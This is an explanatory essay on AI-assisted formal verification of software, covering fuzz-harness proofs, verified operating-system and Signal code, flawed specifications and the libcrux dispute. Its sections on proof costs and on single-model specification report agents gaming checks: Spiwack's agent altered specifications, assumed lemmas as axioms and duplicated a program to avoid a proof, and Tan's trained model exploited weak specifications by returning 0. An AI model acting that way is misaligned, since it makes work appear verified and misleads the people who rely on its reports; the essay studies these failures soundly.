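Necula doubted that his approach would work for programs of realistic size. Checking was fast, but someone had to find the invariants and the proof, and his simple theorem prover could do this only for small examples. He thought it would be better for a compiler to produce the proof as it translated the program, starting from guarantees the programming language already gave. That would work for general properties such as memory safety, but those guarantees don't cover what a particular function is supposed to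 do, such as return the largest number in an array. Someone has to write that down, and then a person or an AI system has to find the invariant.

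## What AI systems have proved about real software

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an October 2026 project by Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, on 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote proofs about the libraries' compiled code. The project largely avoided having to write down what each function should do, because other programmers had already written tests that came close to a specification.

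### From fuzz tests to theorems

A *fuzz test* runs a program on random inputs and checks for crashes. Someone first writes a *harness*, a short piece of code that passes a block of bytes to the part of the library under test, such as the function that opens an image file. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs harnesses for open-source software.

A harness already contains most of a specification, because it fixes where the input enters and everybody agrees that the library shouldn't crash. Claude only had to replace "for the inputs we tried" with "for every input". The resulting theorems have roughly this form: for every input smaller than 64 MiB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of inputs that one such theorem covers has more than 161 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry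 Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved such theorems for 239 harnesses across the 123 libraries.

The theorems are about machine instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design, so they need a mathematical model of how a RISC-V computer behaves. The machine's state consists of the contents of its memory and registers and the address of the next instruction. Each instruction turns one state into another. An addition, for example, puts the sum of two registers into a third and moves on to the next address. Programs also request memory and file contents from the operating system, so the model describes how Linux responds. It assumes that the program runs in a single thread, has a fixed limit on memory, and is stored in one file with all its library code.

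Rocq's kernel checked that each proof establishes its theorem about those instructions in that model. It could not check that the model matches a real processor or the real Linux. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the theorem is about the compiler's output. A proof of this kind would have covered the release build of Bun, where compilation removed an assertion and the work inside it. But most phones and servers have Arm or x86 processors. The same library compiled for one of those is a different program, and anyone who wants to rely on the existing proof for it has to trust a compiler.

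Working at this level makes proofs extremely long. One of the libraries, cJSON, reads a common text format for data. Claude's proof for it has about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4, whose proof also established much more. The proofs total about 180 million lines, which would take one reviewer about 650 years to read at 200 lines an hour. EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks.

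When Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, which relies on another outlet's account, reports that the project found hundreds of bugs that testing had missed for years. In one, a counter in a decompression routine could drop below its minimum and cause the program to write outside the permitted memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers are unlikely to find a bug like that because they depend on trying a great many inputs, and inputs that large are slow to run. A third depended on the order in which a program used its open files. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files.

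The number 123 is not a success rate, because Anthropic is also publishing specifications for harnesses that Claude could not prove. Some of the theorems are about patched code, so they don't help a library's users until its maintainers accept the patches. Each theorem also covers only the code that its harness reaches and only one kind of fault, so an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would still satisfy it.

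### An operating system and a messaging app

Two other projects from the same autumn proved more about what the software does, but people had to do more of the work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small operating system used in teaching. (Zeldovich also worked on the Anthropic project.) The main theorem is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can only respond on the screen with "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This holds for any timing of eight processor cores, the disk and the interrupts, even if the power fails at any moment and the machine restarts.

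A short theorem like this covers a lot of code. The system could print the wrong thing if it mixed up two programs' memory, or if two cores changed the same data at once, so the proof has to rule out both faults. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped write about 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or about 240 lines of Rocq per line of code. The work took 102 days, including building the underlying framework, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

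Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned Claude's proof in detail and were closely involved in designing its intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The theorem allows a system that prints nothing, because it limits what may be printed but doesn't require any output. They addressed this by running xv6 and seeing that it does print.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the second project, in which AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code library of Signal, the encrypted messaging app, as compiled for Arm processors. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted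 a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification.

The proofs have about 6.5 million lines. About 1.2 million deal with the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million with the individual machine instructions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The result depends on only about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of Arm instructions, which people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read those lines in about 22 working days but would need nearly 24 years to read the proofs.

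### Proving a given statement, or writing all three parts

In all three projects, people either supplied the statement to be proved or helped to write it. Benchmarks suggest that AI models do much worse when they must also write the specification. The *vericoding* benchmark of September 2025 gave models a formal specification and tested whether they could write code together with a machine-checked proof that the code meets it. They solved 27% of the problems in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. Dafny and Verus use a solver for much of the proving, which probably explains part of the gap. On another benchmark, VeriContest, where models had to write the specification, the code and the proof, they succeeded on fewer than 7% of the problems.

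Part of the difference arises because the chances of getting each part right multiply. If a model had an independent 41% chance of getting each of the three parts right, it would get all three right about 7% of the time.

The more important reason is that the kernel can check whether a model's proof is right but not whether its specification is. Suppose a model proves a given statement on 10% of its attempts. Because the kernel rejects each failure, the model can keep trying, and it has about an 88% chance of finding a proof within 20 attempts. If the same model wrote 20 specifications and two were right, the kernel couldn't pick out those two. Failed attempts to prove the code correct may reveal that a specification requires something impossible. But a specification that requires too little makes the proof easier, so the mistake doesn't cause a failure.

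A model that receives the specification also has more freedom than a mathematician with a conjecture, because it can rewrite code that is hard to prove correct, as long as the new version meets the same specification.

These scores go out of date quickly. The September 2025 models had trouble with short exercises in Lean, and 14 months later Chaudhuri and colleagues had Lean proofs about Signal. Models have also improved at writing specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a Lean benchmark that asks for specifications as well as verified code. Claude Code wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems. The "arguably" is hard to avoid because no program can confirm that a formal statement means the same as an English description. Self-contained exercises are also easier to specify than a function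 deep inside a large program, where the right behaviour depends on the rest of the program.

### Specifications that come with the task

For some tasks, a program can generate the specification. Every translated program, for instance, should do what the original did. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes any Rocq code and produces the theorem that a correct Lean translation must satisfy. People review the tool once instead of reviewing a specification for each piece of code. The fuzz-test project used much the same idea, because the requirement that no input causes a crash also applies to every library.

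Theorem tested its tool on *Logical Foundations*, a textbook with 1,276 formal statements. For each statement, an AI agent wrote a Lean version, another program converted that version back into Rocq, and the agent then had to prove in Rocq that the result was equivalent to the original.

The tool requires equivalent statements to match part by part. Two types of data are equivalent if each can be converted into the other and back without losing anything, but applying this definition to statements would make all true statements equivalent, because a proof of one can always be exchanged for a proof of another. An agent could then translate "this compiler is correct" as "1 = 1".

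Agents translated and verified 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without help. Of the other 39, six were very hard and blocked the remaining 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. The proofs came to about 215,000 lines for 6,000 lines of Rocq. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 years for the whole job, which it calls a 350-fold speed-up. That figure is generous, because it compares an estimate of the manual work with only the 15 hours spent on the six statements and leaves out the time spent building the tool.

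The agents failed when they took on too much at once. More than 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and a single statement can depend on as many as 61. When an agent tried to translate a statement together with everything it depended on, each additional dependency cut successes to about a third, and no attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded. Theorem solved this by giving the agent the earlier translations as already verified, so it had to prove only one new piece at a time. Contracts let programmers divide a large program in the same way.

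### Bugs that appear once someone states what must be true

Some of the best evidence for formal methods comes from attempted proofs that failed because the statement was false. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, compared what AI models found when reviewing a design with what they found when trying to prove or disprove a formal statement.

The Monad blockchain decides which transactions to include before it has carried out the most recent ones, so it relies on account balances that are three blocks old. A user who had enough money for a transaction fee three blocks ago may have spent it since. If she can't pay when the system reaches her transaction, the chain halts. To prevent this, Monad reserves 10 MON, its currency, in each account for fees and cancels most transactions that would dip into the reserve. The statement to prove was that everyone whose transaction is accepted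 can pay the fee when it runs.

An early version of the design checked only the sender's reserve. But a transaction from Bob can trigger a program that empties Alice's account, and then Alice can't pay. The developers discovered this in July 2025 while writing the proof by hand, which took four person-weeks. When they gave the same design document to Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, it missed this problem but found a different, perhaps subtler one.

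They ran more trials on a second bug, in a design that let users change the size of their reserve.

| Date (2026) | Model | Asked to review the design | Working with a formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 | No trial reported | Found it, when told to look for a counterexample |
| March | GPT-5.4 | Found it | No trial reported |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Missed it | Found it while attempting a proof |
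| March | Gemini Pro 3.1 | Missed it and reported false bugs | Found it after reading a proof of an older design |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Found it | No trial reported |

Two models found the bug only with the help of formal work, but newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic found it by review alone. Category Labs can't tell whether those models' training data included its earlier discussions, and it considers the sample too small for firm conclusions.

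A third bug suggests that the benefit comes mostly from the specification. It was in C++ code that the developers had not yet verified, and it had crashed a computer on Monad's test network. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the bug in repeated reviews. It missed it again, and produced a bogus proof, when given a formal specification of the function and asked to sketch a proof. It found the bug when the developers asked for a counterexample to the specification. Category Labs now writes the specification first, asks for counterexamples, and tries to prove a statement only after the agents have stopped finding any. Its agents have sometimes spent days trying to prove a false statement, then found a counterexample at once when someone asked for one.

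A larger experiment by Anthropic supports the same conclusion. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of programs with 21 known bugs. With only the source code, it found 11 by reviewing the code and 8 by writing informal proofs of correctness, which no kernel checks. When the researchers also supplied the rule that each bug broke, review found 20 and informal proofs found all 21. Supplying the rules made far more difference than the choice between review and proof. Fuzzing with the model's help found none of the bugs without the rules and one with them. The newer models could recall many of the older bugs from training, so the scores may be too high, but recall would have helped both methods.

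Still, a full proof can find faults that few people would think to look for. While verifying some C++ code, Category Labs found a function that read past the end of one 32-byte array and into the next. The arrays were side by side in memory, so the code seemed to work, but the C++ standard forbids such a read and lets compilers assume it never happens. The developers wrote a small program with a similar fault, in which a loop overwrote the number 123 with 0. The compiled program still returned 123, because the compiler had assumed the loop couldn't reach that number. Claude Opus 4.8 had missed the original fault even when the developers asked it to look for violations of this kind.

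Finding bugs is also the easier goal, since one counterexample is enough. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude to formalize part of Anthropic's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a run doesn't show the remaining code is correct.

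### What the proofs cost to write and maintain

The reported time and expense of verification vary widely. Inc. Russia reports that a researcher at an American university and her colleagues built an AI tool that completed a verification of Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500. A comparable project had taken three specialists five months. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that verifying VEIL, the subject of a paper the company was writing, took one to two times as long as the paper and revealed a bug. In both cases, people had already worked out what they wanted to prove.

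*Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes an attempt to build a small SAT solver by writing only the specifications and leaving nearly all the code and every proof to an AI agent. The conditions were favourable, since Spiwack has a doctorate in formal proof and chose a program with a clear specification. The main invariant was still about 50 lines long, and Spiwack's first version left parts out. Each mistake led to a long wait while the agent tried to prove something false. Spiwack concluded that the method was much faster than writing the program and its proofs by hand, but probably slower than writing the program without proofs.

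Generating the proofs also used up a week's model allowance in under two days. Spiwack guesses that they cost about a hundred times as much as the code. At that ratio, proofs for GitHub's $120,000 rewrite would have cost around $12 million. One small experiment can't establish the ratio for large programs, and prices are falling, but a company would have to value correctness highly to pay that much. Switching to a cheaper model wasn't a solution in September 2026, because the one Spiwack tried gave disastrous results.

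Reviewers also need to watch for agents that take shortcuts. Spiwack's agent altered specifications, assumed lemmas as axioms instead of proving them, and once duplicated the entire program to avoid proving that a change to it was correct. Succinct never caught Claude taking such shortcuts. When a mistake in the definitions made a theorem too weak, Claude proved the stronger version that the paper needed. The model or the task may explain the difference. In either case, a reviewer has to check the statements after each change. A changed statement is easy to miss among thousands of lines of new proof, so Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements in a separate place.

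Spiwack found that agents are good at repairing proofs after a program changes. They update the proofs to match the change and add missing lemmas in other files, which people find tiring. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved their entire 1.6-million-line xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, which would have been an unattractive job to do by hand.

However, someone still has to run the agents every time the software changes, and proofs about compiled code go out of date especially easily. The old theorem no longer applies to what users run once the compiled instructions change, which happens with a library's next release and may happen when the same release is rebuilt with an updated compiler. Anthropic expects that reusing parts of earlier proofs will reduce the cost. Slow proof updates can also delay changes to the software. Inc. Russia reports that Apple is cautious about updating a cryptographic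 library it has verified because the audits take so long. At Category Labs, the software changed before the proof was updated. The company's proof about running transactions in parallel covers a simplified version of the code from February 2025, and the developers are still adapting the proof to the current code.

Spiwack raises a different problem, which cheaper models won't solve. The agent wrote more than 7,000 lines of proof that Spiwack did not understand. When a proof took a long time, Spiwack couldn't tell whether the agent was lost or the program was badly designed. People who write proofs by hand notice when a design makes their work hard and fix it, while an agent uses more tokens.

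Spiwack also had to keep reading the code, because a specification of the right answer doesn't cover how the program reaches it. The agent would choose a slower method if that made the proof easier. A specification can also limit the number of steps, but then someone has to prove that the program stays within the limit.

Some software has no obvious specification. Spiwack wrote none for the solver's parser, which reads the input file, or for its command-line interface. The parser seems easier to specify, because one could require that writing out a formula and reading it back gives the same formula. Claude proved a similar property for compressed files in zlib. It is harder to say what would make a command-line interface correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. An engineer can state exactly what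 the engine must do, but the seat depends on taste and on what drivers ask for. Keles is optimistic about proofs for software like databases and thinks that trying to verify user interfaces is hopeless, although one can still prove particular facts about them.

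## Whether the specification says what people want

A program can be proved correct and still be useless if the specification is wrong, as with the version of *pairs* that returned only zeros. The same can happen with sorting a list of numbers, where the obvious specification fails even though everybody knows what the result should look like.

### Specifying a sort

Suppose the specification is "for every list of numbers, the output is in ascending order". A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, since an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof takes a line or two, and a kernel would correctly accept it.

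The natural fix is to require the output to have the same elements as the input. This rules out the empty list unless the input is also empty. But if "same elements" means only that each number in either list appears somewhere in the other, the program can still drop or add repeats. A stricter version requires each number to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input. Here are the verdicts under each version for the input 3, 1, 3:

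| Output | In order | In order, same elements | In order, each number equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 1, 3 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 1, 1, 3 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 1, 3, 3 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The strictest version of the specification permits exactly one output for any list of numbers, but it may be too weak for other data. If a shop uses the program to sort its orders by date, the specification allows two orders with the same date to appear in either sequence. If a clerk had already arranged the list by customer, orders with the same date might no longer be arranged that way.

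### Four ways to get it wrong

The versions that accepted 1, 3 were *too weak*: they allowed the correct output and some wrong ones as well.

A specification is *vacuous* if its precondition never holds, or holds only in cases nobody cares about. Suppose a program searches a list of numbers sorted in ascending order, and its precondition is "for all positions *i* and *j*, the number at *i* is less than the number at *j*". The programmer forgot to add "if *i* comes before *j*". When *i* and *j* are the same position, the condition requires a number to be less than itself, so only the empty list qualifies. A search that always returns "not found" therefore meets the specification.

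A *contradictory* specification is one that no output can satisfy for some input. If the strictest sorting specification required each number to be larger than the one before, no output would satisfy it for the input 3, 1, 3. People usually discover this mistake when they can't finish the proof. It is much more dangerous in the description of a component that the proof relies on without checking, because there it acts as a false axiom.

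A specification can match a request exactly and still not describe what the user needs. For example, a user asks for file names "in order of their character codes", and the program is proved to list them that way. The user then finds *file10* listed before *file2*, and *Zebra* before *apple*. Comparing the specification with the request would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the request.

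A forum thread that Freeman (2026) began, *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, shows two faults in one statement. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and it carries a $1 million prize, as the Riemann Hypothesis does. A public collection of Lean statements gave two alternatives, that smooth solutions exist or that they break down. Tomas Skrivan, who remembered the collection as mostly AI-generated, noticed that neither could be true. The first required a solution's duration, an ordinary number, to equal infinity. The second required a solution that could not be extended to a later time. But the region of space was only a default value, so a proof could replace it with an empty region, where every equation about a fluid holds and any solution can be extended. Within four hours, Mirek Olšák had posted a joke "solution" in Lean that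 required no knowledge of fluids.

### When one model writes everything

If one person writes the specification and another writes the program, the proof checks whether they interpreted the request the same way. Suppose each misreads one requirement in 20, independently of the other. When only one of them misreads a requirement, the program and the specification disagree and the proof fails. A misreading goes undetected only if both make the same one, which happens for at most one requirement in 400. If a single AI model with the same error rate writes both from one reading, the program and the specification always agree, so an undetected misreading affects one requirement in 20. The rate for two copies of the same model would probably fall between these, since they are likely to interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way.

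The model can also change the specification when a proof fails. An agent that keeps editing the specification until the checker accepts the proof will tend to end up with a weaker one, and Spiwack's agent did alter specifications.

Locking the specification prevents such edits but leaves existing gaps in place. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a small open model to write Dafny programs for specifications it was not allowed to alter. Programs that Dafny verified received the highest reward. Over nearly 200,000 verifier runs, the average reward on unseen tasks rose from 2.2% of the maximum to a peak of 58.1%.

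Tan then read some of the programs. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, and the model returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, so the model called it. Dafny had made no error in either case. Tan looked closely at only five tasks, so the thesis doesn't show how much of the improvement came from programs like these.

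### How often specifications are wrong

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 grade all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark on whether the specification matched the English description, whether it gave the solution away, and how hard the task was. Of these, 1,149 passed the filter. The filter also removed tasks for being too easy, and the grades were one model's judgments, so this doesn't show that half of the specifications were wrong. On the filtered tasks, the average reward peaked at 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. We would expect lower rewards if the earlier model had learned partly from bad specifications, but the filtered tasks were also harder.

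*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) measured this more directly by asking ten models to write specifications in Verus for 1,006 programming problems. A specification counted as correct if its precondition was equivalent to the reference and its postcondition accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. GPT-5.5 did best, with 57.16% correct. Claude Opus 4.7 got 27.24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 22.56%.

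GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of the same problems, so it evidently understood most of the ones it failed to specify. Each model had only one attempt, and some of the failures may have been specifications that didn't compile, which wouldn't mislead anyone. Claude Code's much higher score on CLEVER isn't comparable, because an agent can revise its work, and the exercises and the standard of validity were different.

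People make these mistakes too. For VeriContest, a coding agent drafted most of the reference specifications and human experts reviewed them for gaps. Automated tests then found 60 postconditions that still accepted wrong answers, equal to about 6% of the problems. Most of these specifications were only a few dozen lines long, and the reviewers had been looking for this kind of fault.

### The libcrux dispute

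In early 2026, two companies argued publicly over what had been proved about a "formally verified" library. Cryspen develops libcrux, a Rust cryptographic library partly verified with the proof tool F\*. On February 5, Symbolic Software, which sells cryptographic audits, reported vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. In *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Symbolic Software objected to Cryspen's claim that libcrux offered "the highest level of assurance".

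Cryspen replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan acknowledged two bugs, one in fallback code for a particular platform and one in a wrapper around verified code. Both were outside the verified code, and Bhargavan said nobody had yet found a bug inside it. Bhargavan also pointed out that libcrux was a young, pre-release library, that its repository listed which modules had proofs, and that users still had to trust the compiler and the verification tools. Cryspen was rewriting its documentation to be more precise.

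Symbolic Software then examined the verified part and reported three errors there. Its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", traces the simplest one to a copied number. ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys, compresses numbers and later decompresses them, and both steps involve a division rounded to the nearest whole number. This is usually done by adding half the divisor first, then dividing and dropping the remainder. Compression divides by 3,329, so the specification rightly adds 1,664. Decompression divides by a power of two, such as 16, so it should add half of that, 8, but the specification added 1,664 there as well. With a divisor of 16, it therefore decompressed 0 to 1,664/16, or 104, instead of 0.

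Another error was a missing conversion. ML-KEM stores polynomials in two forms, and the specification for encryption added a polynomial in one form to a polynomial in the other, which is like adding metres to feet.

In both cases libcrux's Rust code was right and the specification was wrong. Symbolic Software argues that even complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition. But the code and the specification gave different results, so an attempt to complete the proof would have failed and exposed the errors. They survived from August 2024 because the build settings *admitted* the module connecting the two, meaning F\* accepted its statements without checking their proofs.

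The third error was a false lemma that a function for reading 12-bit numbers always returns 0 or 1, although such numbers can be as large as 4,095. The build skipped proofs in slow modules by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned them back on. The project's status table nevertheless listed the lemma's module as fully verified.

Bhargavan's reply came before these three findings and does not address them. It does say that every change to the repository must pass verification again before the developers merge it, which is hard to reconcile with settings that skip some of the proofs.

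The following week, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) also reported a false description of processor instructions, which libcrux's proofs about digital signatures took as an axiom. This is the dangerous case of a wrong statement about a trusted component. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) later counted 13 vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, but anyone can check the arithmetic in the decompression example.

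Bhargavan also gives an example where the proofs ran but the specifications were wrong. HACL\*, an older verified library used in Firefox and Linux, came into use in 2017. Since then its developers have twice found errors in its specifications, and each time they had to change the code and the proofs. A successful proof does not reveal such an error, because the code contains it too.

### Ways to check a specification

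The most direct check is to give the specification an input and a proposed output and see whether it accepts the pair. For sorting, the input 3, 1, 3 with the wrong output 1, 3 is enough to expose the weak version of "same elements". Xie and colleagues made such examples by putting errors into correct programs and collecting the wrong outputs, and used about 2,250 for each problem. One problem asked for the first and last positions of a number in an ordered list, or −1 twice if the number was missing, but its specification accepted −9 and −8 as an answer.

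Running the libcrux specification on a published test case would also very likely have exposed the missing conversion, because the omission changes the result for nearly every input. The Lean specification in Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* is executable so that it can be tested this way.

However, a test covers only the examples someone tried, and someone has to know the right answer to each. Xie and colleagues could turn only 85% of their postconditions into runnable programs. Forward secrecy, one of the properties proved for Signal, is even harder to test this way because it concerns everything an attacker might do, and a single input and output can't show that.

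One can also check a specification by damaging the program and seeing whether the proof breaks. If a sorting program throws away its last element and still passes, the specification must be too weak. Chaudhuri and colleagues tried a version of this on Signal by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases their system proved that the damaged version was insecure. That is stronger evidence than a failed proof, which might mean only that the prover didn't find a proof that exists. But two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known. Some changes are also harmless, such as examining a list from the other end, so someone has to decide whether each change that still passes matters.

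A third approach is to prove statements that should follow from the specification. For example, sorting a list twice should give the same result as sorting it once, and the output should be as long as the input. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, neither statement follows, and the failed proofs would help the author find the missing requirement. For encryption, the obvious statement to prove is that decrypting an encrypted message recovers the original, apart from any failures the standard allows.

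A specification can imply all of these consequences and still be wrong. One that required *descending* order would pass both sorting checks. A contradictory specification implies everything, so it passes every check of this kind. A sensible first step is therefore to prove that at least one realistic input meets the precondition and that every input that meets it has an acceptable output. This catches vacuous and contradictory specifications, including the Navier–Stokes statement, but not weak ones.

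Two people can also write the specification separately, each working from the request and not from the other's work, and try to prove the versions equivalent. If the versions are not equivalent, at least one is wrong, but equivalence proves little if both people read an ambiguous request the same way. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) describes a tool that translates Apple's formal models of cryptographic algorithms into Isabelle, so that outsiders can analyse them in a different prover. A mistake in the original model would carry over into the translation.

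Clover, a system that Sun and colleagues built for Dafny, automates some of this comparison. It takes a program, its formal annotations and an English description, has a language model rebuild one from another, and rejects the program if the results don't match. On a set of small textbook programs, it accepted up to 87% of the correct programs and none of the incorrect ones. But all three can match and still be wrong if the English description leaves out a requirement. Language models are also less reliable with formal statements than with English. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 only the formal specification of a problem, its rate of correct code fell from 97.51% to 77.44%.

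The last remedy is for people to read the specification. Microsoft's specification follows the published standard closely, with the same loops in the same order, so a reviewer can compare the two documents line by line. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library, relies heavily on this kind of review. Language models wrote its specifications, assembly code and proofs, and people reviewed only the specifications. Chaudhuri and colleagues likewise had experts review every specification for Signal.

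Reviewers can miss errors even in a short text, as the 60 faulty postconditions in VeriContest show. A leading expert in verified cryptography wrote the wrong constant in libcrux. It was in a two-line function, just below another function where the same constant was correct, so it would have looked familiar.

None of these methods reliably finds a specification that matches the wording of a request but not what the person needs. Showing examples to the person who made the request comes closest. Someone who would never question the phrase "in order of their character codes" may object immediately to a list that puts *file10* above *file2*.

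### How much people would have to read

Whether this review is manageable depends on how long the specification is. The table gives rough estimates for an application with a million lines of code, using three ratios of specification to code from earlier projects. It assumes, as before, that a reviewer checks 200 lines an hour.

| What the reviewer reads | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The code itself | 1,000,000 | 3.6 years |
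| A specification at seL4's ratio, about a third of the code | 333,000 | 1.2 years |
| A specification at VeriContest's ratio, 31.6 lines for 37.4 of code | 845,000 | 3.1 years |
| A specification at the ratio of the lock verified in Verus, 200 lines for 145 of code | 1,379,000 | 5.0 years |

At these ratios, reviewing the specification at best saves some work over reading the code, and at worst takes longer. But the ratios from VeriContest and the lock come from small pieces of code, where the specification has to describe nearly everything the code does. In a large program, people need to read only the outermost contracts. If the application offers its users 2,000 operations, and each needs a specification of VeriContest's average length, the specifications total about 63,000 lines, which the reviewer could read in 53 working days. Formal statements are dense, though, and at 50 lines an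 hour the review would take 211 working days.

A single property of the whole application can be much shorter to state. "No input causes a memory error" is one sentence however long the program is, although someone must also review the model of the machine that the proof relies on. Other projects could reuse such a model, for example the one of Arm processors from the Signal proof. Formal verification therefore nearly solves the problem of having too much to read when people want to check only a few general properties. To check everything an application is supposed to do, they still have to read a specification that is shorter than the code but harder to understand.

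The shorter specification also has to change less often than the code. A port such as Bun's, which aims to preserve the program's behaviour, could replace every line of code without changing the outermost specification. Reviewers would then need to read that specification only once for many rewrites.

Any errors the reviewers missed would last just as long. If they missed weak specifications at the rate VeriContest's tests revealed, the specifications for about 120 of the 2,000 operations would still permit wrong behaviour, and proofs against them could pass after every rewrite.

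## What a proof about software leaves out

Even when the specification is right and the proof is valid, a theorem about software describes a mathematical model of the program, which differs slightly from what the machine runs. For example, a whole number in a proof can be any size, but a computer usually stores it in 32 or 64 bits.

### A proved search that failed on large arrays

Binary search finds a number in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that can't contain the number, and repeating. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls* and then tested it. Joshua Bloch later wrote a similar version for Java's standard library. Bloch (2006) reports in *Extra, Extra* that both had the same bug. It remained in the book for two decades and in Java for about nine years, until it broke someone's program.

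The bug is in the line that finds the middle, *mid* := (*low* + *high*)/2. The proof depends on *mid* lying between *low* and *high*, and the average of two whole numbers, rounded down, always does. But Java's ordinary integers stop at 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps around to a negative number.

Suppose the array has 1.5 billion elements and the number is in the upper half. The first pass looks at position 749,999,999 and sets *low* to 750,000,000. On the second pass, *low* + *high* should be 2,249,999,999, but Java stores −2,044,967,297. Half of that is about minus one billion, which is not a position in the array, so the program stops with an error. In C the result is unpredictable.

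Bentley's tests missed the bug because arrays of a billion elements were inconceivable in the 1980s. One fix is *low* + (*high* − *low*)/2, which never produces an intermediate result larger than *high*. Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed out that Bloch's first fix for C was also wrong, because it still added *low* and *high* as signed integers, and the C standard doesn't define the result when that addition overflows.

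Modern verification tools add safety conditions that would have exposed the overflow. A more detailed model therefore closes this gap, though every model still leaves something out.

### Two bugs in an AI-written zlib

The same mistake appeared in 2026 in the software underneath lean-zip, Claude's Lean version of the zlib compression library. In a March talk, *Lean*, De Moura (2026) described the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of lean-zip's main theorems is that decompression reverses compression.

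Kiran Gopinathan's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent spent a weekend trying to break lean-zip. Gopinathan first deleted the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files by hand, based on known attacks on zlib. It found two bugs in 105,823,818 runs.

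One bug was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. A ZIP file's header gives the size of the compressed data, and a file of only 156 bytes can have a header that gives this size as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 makes the total wrap around to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes, and the program reads data into them as if it had unlimited room. The extra data overwrites whatever is next in memory, which is called a *heap buffer overflow* and sometimes lets an attacker take control of the program. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had the bug.

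The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, the code that reads ZIP headers. The parser requests as much memory as the header specifies, without checking that amount against the size of the file. A tiny file whose header specifies several exabytes therefore crashes the program, which is a *denial of service*. The standard unzip program makes this check. No theorem covered the parser, so the proofs didn't rule out the crash.

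One could object that the title of Gopinathan's post is unfair to Lean because neither bug was in verified code. This is a good defence of the theorem, since the developers can repair the runtime and the parser without changing the existing proofs. Gopinathan considers the absence of memory errors in the application code the more remarkable result.

It is a weaker defence of the program, because people run lean-zip together with the parser and the runtime, and someone whose computer has been attacked through a ZIP file won't care which layer failed. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced. It would still hold if lean-zip returned the wrong data for every file from another program, and an attacker's file is unlikely to come from lean-zip.

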